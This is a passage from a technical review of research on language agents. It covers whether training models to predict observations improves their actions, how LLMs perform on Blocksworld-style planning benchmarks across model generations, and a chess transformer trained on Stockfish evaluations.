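For a token with a probability of 1%, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.99 under log loss to 0.0099 under a loss of 1 − p. The model therefore learns little from random file names, but it also learns little from a rare, informative error message. Unlike log loss, 1 − p does not encourage accurate probabilities, because a forecaster minimises its expected loss by assigning all the probability to the most likely token.

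### An audit with wrong and random targets

If a model acts better after learning to predict, the predictions may not be the reason. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are for a method called RWML, in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* The model reads a recorded situation and an action, reasons about them, and writes a prediction of the next observation. It receives a reward of 1 if an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, rates the prediction as similar enough to the target, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards. A different model took the recorded actions, and the trained model never attempts the tasks during training.

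Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. The target was either the true next observation or one from a different recorded step, or else a coin toss decided the reward. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test task in ALFWorld, with and without a list of the currently possible actions in the prompt. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Pass@1, list | Pass@64, list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list | Correct predictions |
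|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 45.75 |
| True targets | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 | 57.00 |
| Mismatched targets | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 | 27.25 |
| Random rewards | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 | 52.75 |

With the list, training with mismatched targets produced 89% of the pass@1 gain that true targets did, and random rewards produced 73%. The model trained with mismatched targets improved this much even though it predicted much worse than the untrained model. Without the list, true targets gave the worst result of the three. In ScienceWorld, which has no such list, true targets gave the highest pass@1 (1.65%, against 1.14% and 1.25%) but the lowest pass@64 of the trained models.

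Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic skills. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out any action in 63% of its steps, often because it wrote something invalid. After training, this fell to between 14% and 20%. The trained models also repeated themselves less and compared alternative actions more often before choosing.

It is harder to explain why random rewards help at all. A reward set by coin toss is independent of what the model wrote, so on average it doesn't push the model in any direction. The remaining explanations are chance drift and the parts of the objective that don't depend on the reward, such as a small bonus for varied output. All three kinds of training included this bonus, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

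The rewards did help. When Che and colleagues shuffled them among predictions for the same situation, pass@1 with the list fell from 37.30% to 28.43% for true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% for mismatched ones. The model may learn the environment's vocabulary when its predictions are rewarded for resembling a real observation, even the wrong one.

The audit shows that an RWML model's improvement over an untrained model is poor evidence that better predictions produced better actions. A second method, in which a teacher given the target corrects the model's predictions token by token, had a similar result in ALFWorld. With the list, pass@1 was 29.29% for true targets and 26.69% for mismatched ones. Correct predictions may still help a little with single attempts, but variation between training runs could also explain gaps this small.

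### Separate tests of ECHO

The audit does not directly settle whether ECHO works for the reason its designers give. ECHO raises the probability of the true reply and never rewards a written prediction, so its prediction loss has nothing equivalent to a coin-toss reward. Its model also acts during training and receives rewards for completing tasks, and Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with a model that received the same kind of rewards. Both models should therefore get the general benefits of reinforcement learning, such as issuing fewer invalid commands. But the comparison does not show that ECHO needed the true replies as prediction targets. A direct test would train ECHO to predict mismatched replies while leaving the true ones in its context.

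Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, ran both RWML and ECHO on Qwen2.5-7B, with these success rates:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 90.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| RWML, then GRPO | 92.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| ECHO | 94.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| CoPE | 95.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

RWML added almost nothing to GRPO, as we would expect if RWML's gains over an untrained model came mostly from general effects of training. ECHO added 3 to 7 points, although its average score in ScienceWorld was lower than GRPO's (44.8 against 52.8). Yu and colleagues propose CoPE, which trains the model to predict its own next three actions in successful attempts. They argue that observations are full of irrelevant text and cover only one step ahead.

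The results are weaker for models that start from expert demonstrations. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions by a stronger model, then trained them with either GRPO or ECHO. On TerminalBench-2.0, pass@1 was 5.6% with GRPO and 5.9% with ECHO for a 4B model, and 12.3% and 9.6% for an 8B model. The 8B model's pass@16 was higher with ECHO, at 25.8% compared with 23.6%. Together with the gain of one success in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that ECHO does little for single attempts at these tasks once a model has learned from an expert. Copying the expert's actions made the 8B model worse at predicting terminal output, so the reason can't be that demonstrations already teach a model to predict replies.

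Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also tried the prediction loss at the earlier stage, on the expert's sessions, and then ran ordinary GRPO. The 4B model's pass@1 rose from 5.6% to 7.2%. The 8B model's pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%, but its pass@16 rose from 23.6% to 27.0%.

They also trained the 8B model on wrong observations, which is the closest test of the audit's question for a token-by-token loss. Before reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 9.2% without any prediction loss, 7.9% with the true observations, 3.7% with observations from other sessions and 7.9% with unrelated computer logs. The observations from other sessions, which were plausible but wrong, therefore did harm, unlike in the audit, perhaps because they also misled the model about when to take each action. True observations did no better than unrelated logs, but their benefits appeared during reinforcement learning, which these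 comparisons don't cover.

Predictions may be more useful for choosing actions when their target is narrower. In *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026), a coding agent states before each command whether it expects a check, such as a test, to pass, and whether it trusts that forecast. The actual result then shows whether the forecast was right. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a 32B model solved 51.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 54.2% with forecasts and a loss on their accuracy, and 57.2% when well-judged trust in a forecast also earned credit for individual steps. Its forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training.

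Some of this gain may come from writing notes before acting, since a version that only summarised past steps reached 52.4%. Ge and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose actions. When the agent predicted failure or had low confidence in its forecast, it generated three alternatives and ran the option with the best forecast. This raised the success rate from 46.2% to 48.6% for a 14B model, and from 57.2% to 57.8% for the 32B model, a difference within the margin of error.

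## How well language models plan in tests

An agent in a terminal sees the result of each command before it chooses the next, so it can make a lot of progress by trial and error. Planning researchers usually set a stricter task, in which the model must write a complete plan in advance and a program then checks it. The prompt states what each action does, so the model needs no experience of the environment, only the ability to choose actions based on their stated effects.

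### A four-block problem

The best-known planning problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give this example:

- Initial state: the red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is on the orange one. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty.
- Goal: the orange block is on the red one.

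Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is clear and on Y; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
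| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is clear and on Y; Y is not clear; the hand is empty |

The shortest plan has four steps: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. The checking program starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. It also accepted GPT-4's plan, which needlessly moved the red block to the table first. A single invalid action makes the whole plan fail, so a plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail at the first step, because the yellow block is on top of it.

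Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but different words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and one block "craves" another instead of being on it. Another version uses random strings as the names. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions. If a language model does worse with them, its success on the original problems depended partly on familiar wording.

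### The argument that language models retrieve plans

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved about 34% of them, far fewer than human volunteers did. On the Mystery version, it solved 4% after seeing one example, and 9% when the example also showed how to track the state after each action. The older GPT-3 solved only 20% of ordinary Blocksworld problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems.

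In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory and do not construct them. One reason was the effect of renaming. Another was that a model spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the problem is, so it can't work out the answer to a hard problem before its first word. They also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to graph-colouring puzzles than at finding them, and that it did worse when it criticised its own answers because it rejected some correct ones.

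They believed other researchers had mistaken knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. A model can list what a wedding requires without making sure that no step blocks another.

LLM-Modulo is a proposed division of labour in which the model suggests a plan, external checkers list the errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes. The plans that pass are as reliable as the checkers, but the system finds nothing if the model never suggests a correct plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that this loop had reached 82% on a sample of the Blocksworld problems.

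A low score on renamed problems is weaker evidence of retrieval than it seems, because the new words can mislead the model. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on Blocksworld problems with 15 different sets of names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and it did worst with words that suggested a different coherent activity, such as "plant" and "harvest". When the names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and translated them back. A score on a single renamed version can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability.

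Names did matter for models of that generation, though. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on the same 40 problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 with the original names and 16 when all of them had been replaced. The sample is small, but only the names changed. GPT-4 had trouble with more than translating the names, since it solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues included a dictionary of the renamed terms in the prompt.

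The argument about computation applies to models that answer immediately, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this changes the prompt or the training, and that step-by-step prompts had so far helped little. Developers trained the next generation of models specifically to write long reasoning.

### The jump in September 2024

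OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5% without a state-tracking example or a dictionary in the prompt. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it solved 37.3%.

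o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible, it correctly identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan anyway in 54%. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved every problem in the original set in a fraction of a second.

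Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar pattern in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. o1-preview solved 94% with the original names and 52% with random ones, and adding an external checker improved its results further. Valmeekam and colleagues now described o1 as an approximate reasoner, whereas they called earlier models approximate retrievers. They still objected, mainly to its cost and the lack of any guarantee that its plans are correct. Kambhampati and co-authors later argued in *Position* (2025) that there is little evidence that a model's intermediate text records its reasoning. A checker can confirm a plan whether or not that text shows how the model reached it.

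### Scores in 2025 and 2026

PlanBench's original problems are now too small to test the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools. The classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

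| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, despite the new names. Identifying them doesn't explain its success, because it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never identified.

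GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, as in LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to have a 50% chance of writing a valid plan that long.

But a large problem may not require much search. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a bad push may be impossible to undo. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On tasks that involved coordinating planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini solved 16.

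Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding a valid one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, used Blocksworld problems in which the blocks needed for the goal, called goal blocks, start in separate towers. With n goal blocks, the shortest plan has this length:

Σ over goal blocks of 2 · (number of blocks on top) + 2(n − 1)

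If one goal block has seven blocks on top of it and another has three, the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. In a series with up to 220 goal blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, it again solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Bohnet and colleagues report these totals but describe the model's plans as nearly always optimal.

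These tests all require the whole plan in advance. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that, given a sufficient budget, acting step by step is never harder than planning in advance, because an agent could write the plan first and then carry it out. An agent that gets feedback may also succeed without planning far ahead. Kambhampati and colleagues raised this objection to results from household simulations such as ALFWorld, where mistakes usually do little harm. The ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified scores in the previous section measure how well agents finish longer tasks but don't separate planning from trial and error.

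### Which part of the training made the difference

All these models write one token at a time, so their scores show that generating text this way doesn't rule out long, correct plans. The scores alone don't show what next-token training contributed, because the strongest models have also had reinforcement learning and write long reasoning before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably explains why GPT-5 scored so much higher than GPT-4.1, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

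Kharlapenko and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They gave 300 four-block puzzles to models of the same size from one family:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery | Average tokens on Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 21% | 0% | 1,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

The third model learned by ordinary supervised training on text written by DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore learn much of the skill needed for ordinary Blocksworld by minimizing log loss, if the data contain long worked solutions, although reinforcement learning helped produce those solutions. QwQ-32B was trained directly with reinforcement learning and did much better on the Mystery version. Its training data also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

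The base model may be more capable than its score of zero suggests. As QwQ reasoned about a Mystery problem, in which "attack" means "pick up", its hidden states for "attack" became more like those for words with the same meaning under other sets of names. When Kharlapenko and colleagues copied these later hidden states into the early part of QwQ's reasoning, its accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, so the adaptation helps to solve the problem. The base model adapted in nearly the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning, so it could already adjust to the new meanings, but it did not write the long reasoning that makes use of them.

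Writing out reasoning before answering also solves the problem that made models fail on star graphs. Bohnet and colleagues note that a set of block towers has the same structure, with the table as the centre and each tower as an arm. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning show that it listed the blocks above a goal block before it chose the first action. Its successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-step example. The amount of computation therefore grew with the size of the problem, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that it cannot do so when a model answers immediately.

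Training on finished plans alone worked less well. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned a model on 4,000 problems per domain, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. It performed poorly on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions and on new domains. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of valid plans on the longer problems by 7%. An invalid plan received partial credit for the longest unbroken run of steps it shared with a reference plan, so a run of three steps out of seven earned 3/7.

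A model may still learn something about consequences from finished plans. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning on such plans, a probe could read from the hidden states whether an action was valid and some facts about the current state. Adding random action sequences to the training data improved this internal world model, much as random walks did for the map of Manhattan.

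### Chess without search

Fixed data can teach strong play if the labels already contain the consequences of each action. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human chess games. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched ahead and estimated the chance of winning. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each, would take one machine about 8,900 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates by supervised training.

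The transformer scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining any later position. It reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans. Against other programs it reached 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only about 1% of their starting positions were in its training data.

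The training was static sequence prediction, since nothing the transformer predicted could change a label. It worked because the search had taken place before training. The labels also cover every legal move, including those that no player chose, so a player's hidden reasons for a choice cannot distort them. An ordinary record of games contains only the chosen moves and the final result. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had learned chess from text, reached a rating of 1755 against other programs, though it differs from the transformer in many other ways.

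Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller models on different targets. A model that predicted the value of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, and one that copied Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Most of this gap seems to come from the difference in the amount of training data, because each position supplies one best move but about 30 move values.

The transformer chooses each move without carrying over a plan from earlier moves. In a winning position, many moves have a value near 100%, so it can switch between different ways of winning until the game is drawn. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%, so the ratings from full games reflect a little search.
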